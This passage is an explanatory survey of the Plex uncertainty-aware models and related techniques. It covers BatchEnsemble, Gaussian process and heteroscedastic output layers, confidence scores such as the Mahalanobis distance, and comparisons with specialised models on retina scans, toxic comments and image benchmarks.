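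Tran and colleagues built Plex on Transformers, networks in which each part of an input can draw on information from the other parts. The vision model, which divides an image into square patches, has versions with about 22 million, 87 million and 325 million weights. The language model has versions with about 77 million, 250 million and 880 million weights. They pretrained the language model on hundreds of gigabytes of English text from the web, and the vision model on either ImageNet-21K, a larger relative of ImageNet, or JFT, a much bigger collection of web images.

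To see whether more images helped, the researchers pretrained vision models on versions of JFT with 300 million and 4 billion images. They then measured accuracy on ImageNet after the models had seen ten labelled examples of each class.

| Pretraining images | 1 million steps | 2 million steps | 4 million steps | 8 million steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 million | 72.1% | 72.9% | 73.0% | 73.0% |
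| 4 billion | 72.7% | 74.4% | 74.6% | Not reported |

Each step used 4,096 images, so the model saw about 16 billion in four million steps. By then it had gone through the smaller collection about 55 times and the larger one about four times. Further training on the smaller collection did not improve the model, but training on new images still did. However, the gain of 1.6 percentage points is modest for 13 times as much data, and it applies to only one measure.

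A larger pretraining dataset is also not better for every purpose. ImageNet-21K is about a tenth the size of JFT, but pretraining on it gave better average few-shot accuracy over nine datasets. Tran and colleagues suspect this is because its images are more like those in the tests. Models pretrained on JFT did better when fine-tuned on all of ImageNet. A developer who wants one model for both few-shot learning and full fine-tuning must accept a slightly worse result on one of them.

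Larger models had higher reliability scores in both vision and language. This seems to be largely because they fit their pretraining data better, since pretraining loss was a good predictor of the overall score. Each step up in size takes about four times as much computation, the same as running an ensemble of four smaller models. Adding ensemble members improved results at every size, but one larger model tended to beat four smaller ones. With a fixed computing budget, it is therefore usually better to enlarge the model first and look for a way to get the benefits of an ensemble with less computation.

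### BatchEnsemble

An ordinary ensemble of four networks takes four times as much memory and computation as one network. Wen, Tran and Ba (2020), in *BatchEnsemble*, reduced this cost by having the members share most of their weights. In each layer, member i has the weights

W_i = W_0 ∘ r_i s_iᵀ

All members share the matrix W_0, and each member i has its own lists of numbers, r_i and s_i. The product r_i s_iᵀ is a matrix made by multiplying every number in r_i by every number in s_i. The symbol ∘ means multiplying each entry in one matrix by the entry in the same position in the other.

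The largest vision version of Plex has layers that turn 1,024 numbers into 4,096. Such a layer has 1,024 × 4,096 = 4,194,304 shared weights. Each member adds 1,024 numbers in r_i and 4,096 in s_i, or 5,120 altogether, about 0.12% of the shared weights. Four members add 20,480 numbers, compared with 12,582,912 for three more full copies of the layer.

For example, suppose W_0 has the rows (2, 1) and (3, 4), and one member has r = (1, 0.5) and s = (2, 1). The matrix r sᵀ then has the rows (2, 1) and (1, 0.5). Multiplying it element by element with W_0 gives the member's weights, which have the rows (4, 1) and (3, 2). For the input (1, 2), the member's outputs are 4 × 1 + 3 × 2 = 10 and 1 × 1 + 2 × 2 = 5.

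The computer can get the same result without ever building the member's matrix:

W_iᵀx = (W_0ᵀ(x ∘ r_i)) ∘ s_i

A member multiplies the input by r to get (1, 1), applies the shared weights W_0 to get (5, 5), and multiplies by s to get (10, 5). Since every member uses W_0, the computer can copy each input once per member and process all the copies together. The ensemble then averages its members' predictions.

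The processor still has to multiply every copy by the shared matrix, so the method is fastest on hardware with spare capacity. Wen and colleagues report that a four-member BatchEnsemble made predictions three times as fast as an ordinary ensemble of four and used a third of the memory. In one image network, four members needed 10% more weights than a single model.

If developers keep the usual batch size during training and divide each batch among the ensemble members, each member sees only part of the data. Wen and colleagues recommend larger batches to make up for this. In Plex, Tran and colleagues saved time by giving members their own parameters only in the last two of the network's 12 or 24 blocks.

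This saving restricts what each member can change. A member can strengthen or weaken everything that comes from one input or goes to one output, but it cannot change a single weight independently of the rest, whereas a member of an ordinary ensemble can.

Wen and colleagues also used BatchEnsemble for lifelong learning. They trained W_0 on the first task and gave each later task its own r and s. Later training does not change the weights used for earlier tasks, so the model cannot forget those tasks. They applied the method to a sequence of 100 tasks made from ImageNet. However, all the shared knowledge comes from the first task, and they acknowledge that such small changes may be inadequate for tasks that differ greatly.

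### Two replacements for the final layer

In an ordinary classifier, the final layer turns the model's internal representation of an input, h(x), into one score for each class, called a logit. Softmax then converts the logits into probabilities. Tran and colleagues tried two layers that treat the logits themselves as uncertain.

Uncertainty about a logit usually makes the final forecast less confident. With two classes, a logit of 2 corresponds to a probability of 0.88. If the logit were equally likely to be 0 or 4, its average would still be 2, but the corresponding probabilities would be 0.50 and 0.98, which average 0.74.

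A Gaussian process layer makes the logits more uncertain for inputs unlike the training data. *Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness* (2020) introduced the version that Plex uses. The layer first transforms the representation into a list of random features:

φ(x) = cos(W h(x) + b)

Here W and b contain random numbers that stay fixed during training. The layer then calculates a logit and its variance, a measure of how uncertain the logit is:

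logit(x) = φ(x)ᵀβ

var(x) = φ(x)ᵀ(I + ΦᵀΦ)⁻¹φ(x)

The weights β are learned in the usual way. I is the identity matrix, and ΦᵀΦ is the sum of φ(x)φ(x)ᵀ over all the training examples, so it depends on which combinations of features appeared in the training data. Suppose there are only two features and all 99 training examples have φ = (1, 0). Then I + ΦᵀΦ is a diagonal matrix with entries 100 and 1. A new input with the same features has a variance of 1/100, while one with φ = (0, 1) has a variance of 1. If φ = (0.6, 0.8), the variance is about 0.64.

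This can make a model less confident about an unfamiliar input. An ordinary classifier is least confident near the boundary between two classes, so it may assign high confidence to an unfamiliar input that lies far from any boundary. *A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness* (2022) recommends accounting for an input's distance from both the boundary and the training data. A Gaussian process layer does this because its prediction depends on both the logit and the logit's variance.

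The method works only if the representation keeps unlike inputs apart. If the earlier layers give a coyote nearly the same representation as a dog, no final layer can detect that the coyote is new. The original method therefore also restricted the weights in the earlier layers to preserve distances between inputs. Tran and colleagues left out this restriction because they found that large pretrained models already had suitable representations.

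A heteroscedastic layer deals with ambiguous labels. The name means that the amount of noise varies from one input to another. *Deep Classifiers with Label Noise Modeling and Distance Awareness* (2021) gives the example of ImageNet's 100 or so dog breeds, which people often find hard to tell apart. The layer draws the logits u from a normal distribution whose mean and covariance both depend on the input, then averages the resulting probabilities:

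u ~ N(μ(x), Σ(x))

p(y|x) = E[softmax(u/τ)]

The temperature τ controls how strongly differences between the logits affect the probabilities. The covariance matrix Σ(x) describes how uncertain each class's logit is and which logits tend to vary together. For a photograph that could show either of two similar breeds, the logits for those breeds should have a lot of noise and the logit for an unrelated class, such as "teapot", should have little.

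With 1,000 classes, Σ(x) has a million entries for every image. The layer therefore approximates it using a smaller matrix with one row per class and R columns. If R is 10, that matrix has 10,000 entries. Developers have to choose R, the rank of the approximation.

In *Correlated Input-Dependent Label Noise in Large-Scale Image Classification* (2021), Collier, Mustafa and colleagues used such a layer to raise accuracy by 2.6 percentage points on ImageNet, to 79.3%, and by 1.6 points on JFT. The patterns it learned matched known sources of confusion, such as similar classes and objects that often appear in the same picture. *A Simple Probabilistic Method for Deep Classification under Input-Dependent Label Noise* (2020) had tested an earlier version by replacing some training labels at random, more often for some classes than for others. The benefit grew as the labels became noisier, which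 suggests that the layer addressed the intended problem.

### What each part contributed

Tran and colleagues compared versions of Plex with different parts and ranked them on every measure in the suite. In vision, every version ranked better on average than the plain pretrained model. The best models combined BatchEnsemble with the heteroscedastic layer for vision and with the Gaussian process layer for language. Compared with plain pretrained models, the full vision version roughly halved calibration error on familiar images and lowered it by about three percentage points on shifted ones.

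BatchEnsemble worked best when the researchers used it from pretraining onwards. They also tried adding it to an ordinary pretrained model just before fine-tuning, with the old weights as W_0 and random starting values for r and s. On ImageNet, this gave worse results on all three measures they compared. They found the same pattern with ordinary ensembles, for which they also report average scores over many vision tests:

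| Model | Prediction score | Uncertainty score |
|---|---|---|
| One model | 91.13 | 92.71 |
| Four models fine-tuned from the same pretrained model | 91.41 | 92.83 |
| Four models pretrained and fine-tuned separately | 91.99 | 93.44 |

The separately pretrained ensemble gained 0.86 points in prediction, about three times as much as the ensemble of four models that started from the same weights. Models that share starting weights probably make many of the same mistakes, so averaging them helps less.

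The final layers are much easier to add. Using either one only in fine-tuning worked about as well as using it in pretraining too. Using the heteroscedastic layer in pretraining improved performance on JFT but gave no advantage after fine-tuning. A developer can therefore take an existing pretrained model and change only its last layer, without repeating pretraining.

Tran and colleagues lacked the computing power to follow the best recipe for the language version of Plex, so they started from the public T5 models and added BatchEnsemble only in fine-tuning. Their language results therefore do not show how well the model could have performed with BatchEnsemble from the start.

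Combining the parts also did not always improve results. On the harder test of unfamiliar chatbot requests, the Gaussian process layer raised the plain T5 model's AUROC from 0.877 to 0.884 and BatchEnsemble raised it to 0.909, but the two together reached only 0.890. This is surprising because the Gaussian process layer is meant for unfamiliar inputs. On the retina tests of selective prediction, the heteroscedastic layer alone matched or beat the full model in all four comparisons.

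The effect of the additions to T5 also depended on model size. On HANS, the test of misleading wording, they raised the medium-sized model's generalisation score from 0.749 to 0.788, but lowered the smallest model's from 0.648 to 0.590 and the largest model's from 0.817 to 0.803. The average ranks support Plex as a good default, but a team with one particular use in mind could reasonably choose a simpler version.

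Tran and colleagues also examined sparse mixtures of experts, which contain many sub-networks but use only a few for each part of an image. A mixture of experts had a higher overall reliability score than the ordinary model, 86.76 compared with 85.99. The gain came from adaptation, while the mixture's uncertainty score was lower, 91.97 compared with 92.71. An ensemble of four mixtures scored 88.66 overall, slightly above the 88.54 of an ensemble of four ordinary models.

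### One default confidence score

A developer also has to choose how to measure the uncertainty of a prediction. For all the open-set tests on fine-tuned vision models, Plex by default uses one minus the largest class probability. This score needs no extra training, takes almost no time to calculate and works for any classifier that produces probabilities.

Other scores would have detected some unfamiliar images better, but choosing among them would have required the tuning that Plex was supposed to avoid. The most accurate alternative measures distances in the model's internal representation and needs a separate calculation for every class, which Tran and colleagues considered too slow for ImageNet's 1,000 classes. Among the faster scores on ImageNet, the largest logit worked best for most single models, while entropy worked best for ensembles.

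The Plex experiments still use different scores for different decisions. They use entropy to choose which retina scans to refer, and the gap between the two largest probabilities for active learning. With only two possible answers, as in a yes-or-no diagnosis, both scores put cases in the same order as the largest probability does. With more answers, the three can disagree. The forecasts (0.5, 0.5, 0) and (0.5, 0.25, 0.25) have the same largest probability. The first has a smaller gap, which makes it seem more doubtful, but the second has higher entropy, at 1.5 bits compared with 1.

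All three scores come from the same forecast, but choosing between them depends on a judgement about what kind of doubt matters. The gap may be the better guide when a label would settle which of two diseases a patient has, while entropy may be better when a doctor would have to investigate every plausible disease.

### The tuning that remained

Plex avoided a good deal of engineering, but its developers still made several choices for particular datasets, domains or kinds of test:

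| Choice | What it depended on | What the developers did |
|---|---|---|
| Weights and final layer | The dataset | Fine-tuned a pretrained model with a new final layer |
| Type of final layer | Vision or language | Used a heteroscedastic layer for vision and a Gaussian process layer for language |
| Training settings | The model and dataset | Set values such as the learning rate, and the temperature and rank of the heteroscedastic layer |
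| Choice of retina model | The medical task | Compared fine-tuned models on selective prediction with familiar scans |
| Few-shot training | The number of examples | Tried training either a simple classifier or the whole model |
| Unfamiliarity score | Whether the model had been fine-tuned | Used probabilities after fine-tuning and distances without it |

Most of these choices come before anyone uses the model to make a decision. Only the retina selection and the distance score were specific to one kind of decision. Fine-tuning still takes the most work. Later language models reduced that work by taking instructions in a prompt, though prompts also need tuning.

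Tran and colleagues chose Plex's final layer, one type for vision and another for language, using the same measures they use to report its performance. Picking the best of several combinations this way tends to make it look slightly better than it would on new tasks.

In few-shot learning, getting the best result required switching methods as the number of labeled examples grew. With one example per class, a simple classifier on top of the frozen model did better than training the whole model, which risks overfitting on so little data. With five or more examples per class, training every weight raised ImageNet accuracy by two to three percentage points.

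Detecting unfamiliar images without fine-tuning required the biggest departure from the usual procedure. Tran and colleagues measured how far a new image's representation z was from the centre of each known class, μ_k:

MD(z) = min_k (z − μ_k)ᵀΣ⁻¹(z − μ_k)

This is the Mahalanobis distance, which accounts for how widely the representations normally spread in each direction, as described by the covariance matrix Σ. Tran and colleagues call this setting "zero-shot", but calculating the class centres still requires labelled images of the known classes. The method does not require any further training of the model's weights.

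The plain distance was unreliable. When the smallest Plex model used it to separate CIFAR-100 images from photographs of house numbers, the AUROC was 0.449, which is worse than chance. Subtracting the distance to the centre of the whole training set, which removes some of the effect of features common to all the classes, raised the AUROC to 0.814. With the largest model pretrained on ImageNet-21K, the adjusted score reached 0.915 on the harder task of separating CIFAR-100 from CIFAR-10, slightly below the 0.934 that the same model reached with fine-tuning and the default score. But a user who chose the plain distance for a different model could have got very poor results.

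### Uncertainty estimates supplied with a pretrained model

Plex relearns its final layer for each dataset, and its uncertainty estimates along with it. Kirchhof, Collier and colleagues (2024), in *Pretrained Visual Uncertainties*, wanted to avoid this step, so that a user could download a vision model with its uncertainty estimates ready to use. They added a small network that takes the model's representation of an image, e(x), and outputs one number, u(e(x)). In the simplest version, it learns to predict the classifier's loss on each image by minimising

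(u(e(x)) − loss)²

The uncertainty network should give a high number to an image on which the classifier usually does badly. Earlier researchers trained such networks together with the classifier, but the two goals conflicted and made the shared representation worse. Kirchhof and colleagues prevented the uncertainty network from changing the main model, so adding the estimates cannot lower the classifier's accuracy.

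Keeping the main model fixed also sped up training, because the researchers could calculate its representation of every image once and store the results. Training the uncertainty network for a large vision model on ImageNet-21K then took less than two and a half hours on a single processor instead of 18 days.

The size of a loss depends on the task, so a network that predicts exact losses may be misleading on a new one. Kirchhof and colleagues therefore trained it to put images in the right order. For any two images, the one with the higher loss should have an uncertainty at least 0.1 higher than the other. If image 1 has the higher loss, the penalty is

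max(0, 0.1 − (u₁ − u₂))

If one image in a pair has u₁ = 0.50 and the other has u₂ = 0.45, the penalty is 0.05, while a difference of 0.1 or more gives no penalty.

The researchers tested the uncertainty estimates on 12 datasets without further training. They classified each image by copying the label of the image with the most similar representation, then checked whether wrong answers had higher uncertainty than right ones. The estimates transferred well to 11 of the datasets. The best three AUROCs were between 0.739 and 0.758, not far below the 0.791 on the pretraining data. Results were better on images similar to ImageNet-21K and worse on specialised tasks such as reading house numbers, where it is hard to know in advance what will cause confusion.

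The estimates mainly reflect ambiguity in the image. They rose when the researchers blurred a picture or covered part of it, and they were usually higher for ImageNet photographs that people had labelled differently. But images from unfamiliar datasets did not get systematically higher values. The estimates would therefore help a hospital find blurred scans, but could miss a clear scan of a disease the model had never learned.

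They are also not probabilities. A value of 0.7 does not mean a 70% chance of error, so a user cannot use it in the expected-cost calculation for deferral. The user would need some labelled examples from the new task to set a threshold. This design needs less training for each task than Plex but supports fewer decisions.

### Do the members of a cheap ensemble differ?

An ensemble can show when a model lacks knowledge only if its members disagree. In *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?*, Zamyatin, Indri and colleagues (2026) questioned whether BatchEnsemble's members do. They trained small image networks on CIFAR-10 and tested them on familiar images, heavily corrupted ones and house numbers. They also included Monte Carlo dropout, which makes several predictions with one network, randomly switching off different parts of it each time.

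| Method | Accuracy, familiar | ECE, familiar | Accuracy, corrupted | ECE, corrupted | AUROC, unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 94.1% | 3.4% | 55.8% | 32.3% | 0.893 |
| BatchEnsemble | 93.8% | 3.2% | 54.7% | 30.8% | 0.888 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 93.6% | 2.1% | 57.8% | 25.1% | 0.884 |
| Ordinary ensemble | 95.2% | 0.7% | 57.5% | 20.6% | 0.924 |

BatchEnsemble performed much like the single network, and its members barely disagreed. On the corrupted images, their average disagreement was 0.008, compared with 0.176 for the ordinary ensemble. In a separate experiment on handwritten digits, the members had almost identical weights and almost always gave the same answers.

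Zamyatin and colleagues also prove that BatchEnsemble can reach only a vanishingly small fraction of the weight combinations open to an ordinary ensemble. The experiments are better evidence than this proof, because Monte Carlo dropout is also restricted to variants of one set of weights, yet its members disagreed more and its calibration improved. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026), a review of the field, attributes the similarity of BatchEnsemble's members to training, in which updates to the shared weights overwhelm each member's own small adjustments.

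These results conflict with those of Wen and colleagues, who found BatchEnsemble competitive with ordinary ensembles. The earlier experiments used wider and deeper networks and trained them for 250 to 375 passes through the data, while Zamyatin and colleagues trained theirs for 75. They suspect that much of the reported benefit came from the larger networks. They did not test Transformers or large pretrained models, so they did not show that BatchEnsemble fails in Plex, where it improved the average rank. But if Plex's members are also nearly identical, the improvement must come from something other than averaging different predictions, and disagreement among the members would be a poor measure of the model's uncertainty.

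How well BatchEnsemble works may depend on the kind of data. *Evaluating Prediction Uncertainty Estimates from BatchEnsemble* (2026) found that the method matched ordinary ensembles on tabular and time-series data with far fewer weights. Its uncertainty estimates usefully ranked cases by difficulty. On some classification datasets, its members disagreed more than those of an ordinary ensemble.

Developers can try to make members differ by starting them further apart, but this adds another setting to choose. *probly* (2026), which describes a software library for uncertainty, draws the starting values of r and s from a normal distribution around 1. The standard deviation is 0.5 for CIFAR-10 and 0.1 for ImageNet, so a method meant to work without redesign can still need adjusting for each dataset.

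Research on cheap ensembles has since moved to larger models. *Quantifying the Uncertainty of Foundation Models with Singular Value Ensembles* (2026) applies the idea to foundation models, large pretrained models that developers adapt to many uses. It cites earlier ensembles of low-rank adapters for language models. An adapter leaves the pretrained weights W_0 unchanged and adds the product of two small matrices:

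W_i = W_0 + B_i A_i

For the layer with 4,194,304 weights, an adapter of rank 8 adds 8 × 5,120 = 40,960 weights, which is eight times as many as a BatchEnsemble member adds but still less than 1% of the layer. An adapter can also change the layer in more varied ways than a BatchEnsemble member, which only rescales inputs and outputs. Developers can use the same pretrained model for every application, but they still have to train a new set of adapters on each application's data.

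## How one general model compared with specialised ones

Plex's developers compared its largest versions with the best published results on a selection of tasks. Most of those results came from models other researchers had built for a single task. Plex beat many of these results in 2022, but specialised models and simpler methods did better on several tasks. The size of its lead depended on the pretraining data and the choice of confidence score.

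### Retina scans from two countries

Band, Rudner and colleagues (2022), in *Benchmarking Bayesian Deep Learning on Diabetic Retinopathy Detection Tasks*, had already tested many uncertainty methods on the American and Indian retina scans. They trained ResNet-50, an older and much smaller type of network, from scratch. Tran and colleagues used the best of these results as baselines. The table also includes a plain pretrained model, which is Plex's network without the ensemble or the modified final layer. This model and Plex were both pretrained on JFT, Google's private image collection.

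| Measure | Scans | Specialised ensemble | Specialised single model | Plain pretrained model | Plex |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | American | 91.6% | 90.9% | 88.7% | 90.0% |
| Accuracy | Indian | 87.6% | 86.8% | 85.5% | 88.8% |
| Log loss (lower is better) | American | 0.25 | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| Log loss (lower is better) | Indian | 0.92 | 1.07 | 0.49 | 0.45 |
| Referral score | American | 95.0% | 94.4% | 94.3% | 92.7% |
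| Referral score | Indian | 77.9% | 78.3% | 79.5% | 84.8% |

The referral score summarises the AUROC on the scans that a model keeps as it refers more of them.

On the American scans, the specialised ensemble did best on all three measures. Tran and colleagues suspect that pretraining on web photographs doesn't help here because retina scans look too different. Plex's overall scores were also lower on satellite images and on slides of bowel cancer tissue.

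On the Indian scans, Plex correctly diagnosed 12 more patients per 1,000 than the ensemble. Its advantage in log loss was much larger. Giving every scan a 50% chance of disease would result in a log loss of 0.69. The ensemble did worse, at 0.92, even though 87.6% of its diagnoses were right, so it must have assigned very high probabilities to some wrong diagnoses.

The best ensemble AUROC, however, rose from 92.5% on the American scans to 94.1% on the Indian ones. This suggests that the ensemble could still rank diseased scans above healthy ones, and that the main problem was that its probabilities were too high or too low. A hospital with some labelled local scans might correct this by recalibrating the model, but that would be per-task tuning.

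Plex's lead in referral on the Indian scans came largely from pretraining on JFT. When the researchers pretrained Plex on the public ImageNet-21K instead, its referral score there fell from 84.8% to 78.9%, only one point above the ensemble's. On the American scans, which matched the training data in patients and cameras, Plex had a lower referral score than the plain model, so its additions would not have improved referral at a similar clinic.

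Tran and colleagues also calculated the referral results using accuracy instead of AUROC, for models pretrained on ImageNet-21K. On the Indian scans, the heteroscedastic layer alone scored 91.2% and the full Plex model scored 90.4%. Both scored 96.3% on the American scans. In the separate test of severe disease, both scored 96.9%, compared with 94.4% for the plain model. On familiar scans in that test, however, the plain model scored 96.3% and Plex scored 95.4%.

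On the Indian scans, every model's accuracy on the remaining scans stopped rising steadily beyond a certain referral rate, because the model was referring scans it had diagnosed correctly and keeping ones it had misdiagnosed. Band and colleagues had seen the same problem with mean-field variational inference, a method that treats a network's weights as uncertain. Its AUROC rose from 91.4% to 93.8% when it referred half the patients, then fell as it referred patients it had diagnosed correctly and with confidence.

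### Learning from few labels

Active learning was one of Plex's clearest successes. With pretraining on JFT, labelling images with uncertain predictions matched the best accuracy from labelling random images with far fewer labels on three of the four datasets.

| Dataset | Reduction in labels needed |
|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 37.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | 31.6% |
| ImageNet | 35.9% |
| Places365 | 10.3% |

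For example, if randomly chosen images needed all 200 labels in the CIFAR-10 budget to reach a given accuracy, images the model was uncertain about would have needed only 125. The saving was smallest on Places365. With pretraining on ImageNet-21K, the saving was roughly 20%.

Without pretraining, choosing uncertain images to label brought no benefit. A model that has learned almost nothing is poor at identifying informative images. On CIFAR-10, the untrained version of Plex began at about 20% accuracy and needed around 200 labels to reach 30%. The pretrained versions began at 50–60% and could gain ten percentage points from about ten labels.

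These experiments show the value of pretraining and of Plex's probabilities for choosing images, but not how much Plex's ensemble and final layer contributed, because the comparison did not include a plain network with the same pretraining.

With only a few labelled images per class, Plex's representation improved the detection of unfamiliar images, and the choice of model changed accuracy by one or two percentage points. But calibration was about the same for every method, and a larger pretraining dataset did not improve it. Few-shot models make more mistakes than fully fine-tuned ones, so accurate confidence matters more for them. Tran and colleagues describe few-shot calibration as an unsolved problem.

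Plex's additions also made little difference on some other image tasks. On neighbouring video frames, Plex was about as accurate as the plain model. It predicted human disagreement about ImageNet photographs better than any other method except a full ensemble, which needs much more computation. It did less well on the smaller CIFAR-10 version of this test.

### Toxic comments and chatbot requests

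In language, Monte Carlo dropout, which switches off random parts of a network, was often a strong rival. On toxic comments, it had better generalisation scores than Plex at every model size. These are the scores for the largest T5 models:

| Comments | Plain T5 | Monte Carlo dropout | Plex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia discussions (familiar) | 0.886 | 0.906 | 0.890 |
| News sites | 0.823 | 0.837 | 0.816 |
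| Comments that mention identities | 0.809 | 0.822 | 0.805 |

Plex also scored below the plain T5 model on both kinds of shifted comment, and the same was true at the two smaller sizes. A company that moderates news comments would therefore have done slightly better without Plex's additions.

Tran and colleagues suggest that detecting toxic comments is difficult because so few comments are toxic and people disagree about the labels. They argue that uncertainty in the final layer is not enough for such data, and that a method should also vary the network's internal representations, as Monte Carlo dropout does. This explanation is incomplete at best, because BatchEnsemble also varies them and had the lowest generalisation scores of the eight methods on both shifted sets.

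On chatbot requests that closely resemble supported ones, Monte Carlo dropout reached an AUROC of 0.917 with the medium-sized T5 model, while Plex reached 0.890. With the largest model, Plex did better, with a combined score of 0.781 against 0.733 for Monte Carlo dropout. In the medium-sized results, this combined score equals the average of AUROC and AUPRC. On MNLI, the two were almost equal at the largest size, with generalisation scores of 0.965 for Plex and 0.964 for Monte Carlo dropout.

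### The price of one default confidence score

By default, Plex detects unfamiliar images using softmax confidence, the largest probability it assigns to any class. On CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10, this score gave Plex an AUROC of 0.954 and the plain pretrained model 0.929. The plain model reached 0.982 with the Mahalanobis distance. Out of 1,000 pairs of one familiar and one unfamiliar image, Plex with its default score would put about 46 in the wrong order, and the plain model with the Mahalanobis distance about 18.

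As in the test without fine-tuning, this score is the smallest distance d_k from an image's representation to the centre of any class k, adjusted by a covariance matrix Σ that all the classes share. Suppose a representation has only two uncorrelated numbers, with variances of 4 and 1. For a class centred at (0, 0), the point (2, 0) has an adjusted distance of 2²/4 = 1, while (0, 2) has an adjusted distance of 2²/1 = 4. Both points are an ordinary distance of 2 from the centre, but (0, 2) is more unusual for this class because the second number varies less.

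Softmax confidence can miss unfamiliar images because it only compares the classes with one another. Suppose two equally common classes have images that follow normal distributions with the same covariance. The correct probability of class k is then proportional to exp(−d_k/2), where d_k is the image's squared Mahalanobis distance from that class. An image with squared distances of 0 and 10 and one with squared distances of 100 and 110 both get a confidence of 0.993. The second image is unlike either class, as its large Mahalanobis distances show.

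Tran and colleagues did not use this score on ImageNet because computing 1,000 distances per image would take too much computation. With representations of 1,024 numbers, multiplying by the full matrix for every class would take about a billion multiplications per image. But all the classes share Σ, so a developer can rescale the representation once and compare it with centres rescaled in advance, which takes about two million multiplications. This makes the computation much less of an obstacle, although it still grows with the number of classes.

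The researchers compared only the cheaper scores on ImageNet's objects and Places365's scenes:

| Test | Model | Softmax confidence | Entropy | Largest logit | Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10 | Plain | 0.929 | 0.944 | 0.953 | 0.982 |
| CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10 | Plex | 0.954 | 0.969 | 0.954 | 0.984 |
| ImageNet against Places365 | Plain | 0.828 | 0.855 | 0.880 | Not tested |
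| ImageNet against Places365 | Plex | 0.831 | 0.857 | 0.831 | Not tested |

In both tests, changing the score improved the plain model more than adding Plex's parts did. On ImageNet, the plain model did better using the largest logit as its score than Plex did with any of the three scores. For Plex, the largest logit and softmax confidence gave identical results. This is probably because Plex averages its members' probabilities, so its only logits are the logarithms of those averages. Ranking images by the largest logarithm gives the same order as ranking them by the largest probability.

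Earlier work had already shown the advantage of the Mahalanobis distance. In *Exploring the Limits of Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Fort, Ren and Lakshminarayanan (2021) fine-tuned a vision Transformer on CIFAR-100 and reached an AUROC of 95.5% with this distance, compared with 91.9% for softmax confidence. The previous record was 85%. Ren and Lakshminarayanan later worked on Plex.

A single run can be misleading, though. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (2022) describes five repetitions of that experiment. The Mahalanobis distance averaged 91.1% and softmax confidence 89.0%, but the standard deviations were 7.9 and 5.0 points. The Plex results are stronger evidence that the difference is real, because the Mahalanobis distance did better with all 14 models that Tran and colleagues compared, by 0.030 to 0.060.

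Newer scores have improved on the plain Mahalanobis distance. *MahaVar* (2026) introduces a score that also takes into account how much an image's distances to the different classes vary. In its developers' own tests on ImageNet, this score had the best average results across three networks on every near test and on two of the three far tests.

Other specialised scores are risky to use with a different network. According to *MahaVar*, two methods named SCALE and ASH-S scored highest with ResNet-50, but their average AUROCs fell to 0.69 and 0.23 with a vision Transformer. An AUROC of 0.23 is worse than guessing, because the method usually rates familiar images as more unfamiliar than new ones. Softmax confidence is seldom the best score, but in the Plex experiments it never did worse than guessing.

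### How fair the comparisons were

Plex was compared with published baselines that varied greatly in size and age. On MNLI, the baseline was a T5 model with 11 billion weights, about 12 times as many as the largest T5-Plex. On HANS, it was the base version of RoBERTa, a relative of BERT. For separating ImageNet from Places365, it was a method from 2019. For unseen groups of CIFAR images, the baseline had no large-scale pretraining, and Tran and colleagues acknowledge that pretraining accounts for much of Plex's lead there.

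Outside researchers also couldn't fully reproduce the best vision results, because JFT is private. Google released only the Plex models trained on public data. On the Indian retina scans, the public version was still slightly more accurate than the specialised ensemble, at 88.4% compared with 87.6%. The much larger gain in referral required JFT.

These comparisons cannot show whether general methods are better than specialised ones, because Plex used a large pretrained network and many of its rivals did not. That doesn't matter to someone choosing a model, who needs good results whether they come from the design or from more data. A fairer test of the methods would apply the specialised ones to the same network. The Plex experiments include a few such tests, and in several of them the simpler or more specialised choice did at least as well: the heteroscedastic layer for retina referrals,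 Monte Carlo dropout for toxic comments, and the Mahalanobis distance for unfamiliar images.

Comparing Plex with the plain pretrained model is the best way to measure the effect of Plex's own additions. On the Indian scans, the additions raised accuracy by 3.3 percentage points with JFT and by 1.2 points with ImageNet-21K. They raised AUROC by 0.025 on CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10, but by only 0.003 on ImageNet against Places365. Most of these gains are useful, but they are smaller than some of the differences between Plex and older published records.

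### General and specialised models for retina scans since 2022

Later researchers have compared better-matched models. Many use RETFound, a network pretrained on 1.4 million ordinary photographs and then 1.6 million retinal images. It specialises in retinal images but can serve many tasks after fine-tuning. Researchers usually compare it with DINOv2, a general model that Meta pretrained on 142 million ordinary images.

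In *Is an Ultra Large Natural Image-Based Foundation Model Superior ...?*, Hou, Zhou and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned DINOv2 and RETFound with the procedure that RETFound's developers had used. For diabetic retinopathy, the largest DINOv2 model had AUROCs of 0.850 to 0.952 on three datasets, and RETFound had 0.823 to 0.944. The gap could be much wider on data from a different source than the fine-tuning data. After fine-tuning on the Indian scans from the Plex tests, DINOv2 had an AUROC of 0.817 on another dataset, and RETFound had 0.725.

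RETFound did better at predicting diseases outside the eye. It used retinal images to predict heart failure within three years with an AUROC of 0.796, compared with 0.771 for the best DINOv2 model. It also did better on heart attacks and strokes, and it still did better when tested on patients from the UK Biobank, a separate health study. Hou and colleagues suggest that RETFound learned fine details of blood vessels during pretraining by reconstructing hidden parts of retinal images.

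A model that ranked patients well could still give inaccurate probabilities. For strokes, RETFound had a higher AUROC than the medium-sized DINOv2 model but also a higher calibration error (0.212 compared with 0.024). A clinic would prefer RETFound to screen the patients most at risk, but might prefer DINOv2 to tell patients their risk.

General models can also be much smaller than specialised ones. In *When Do Domain-Specific Foundation Models Justify Their Cost?*, Isztl, Spitznagel and colleagues (2025) trained 12 or 13 models on each of four tasks under nearly identical conditions. On swelling of the central retina, a general network with 28 million weights reached 99.24% accuracy, compared with 99.06% for the specialised model RETFound, which has 303 million. RETFound led only in sorting diabetic retinopathy into five grades, where it reached 71.15%.

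RETFound's lead may be partly due to its size rather than its specialised pretraining, because it is larger than any general network in the comparison, the largest of which had 87 million weights. The accuracies are also each model's best on its validation data, so they may be slightly too high, and they do not measure performance at other hospitals.

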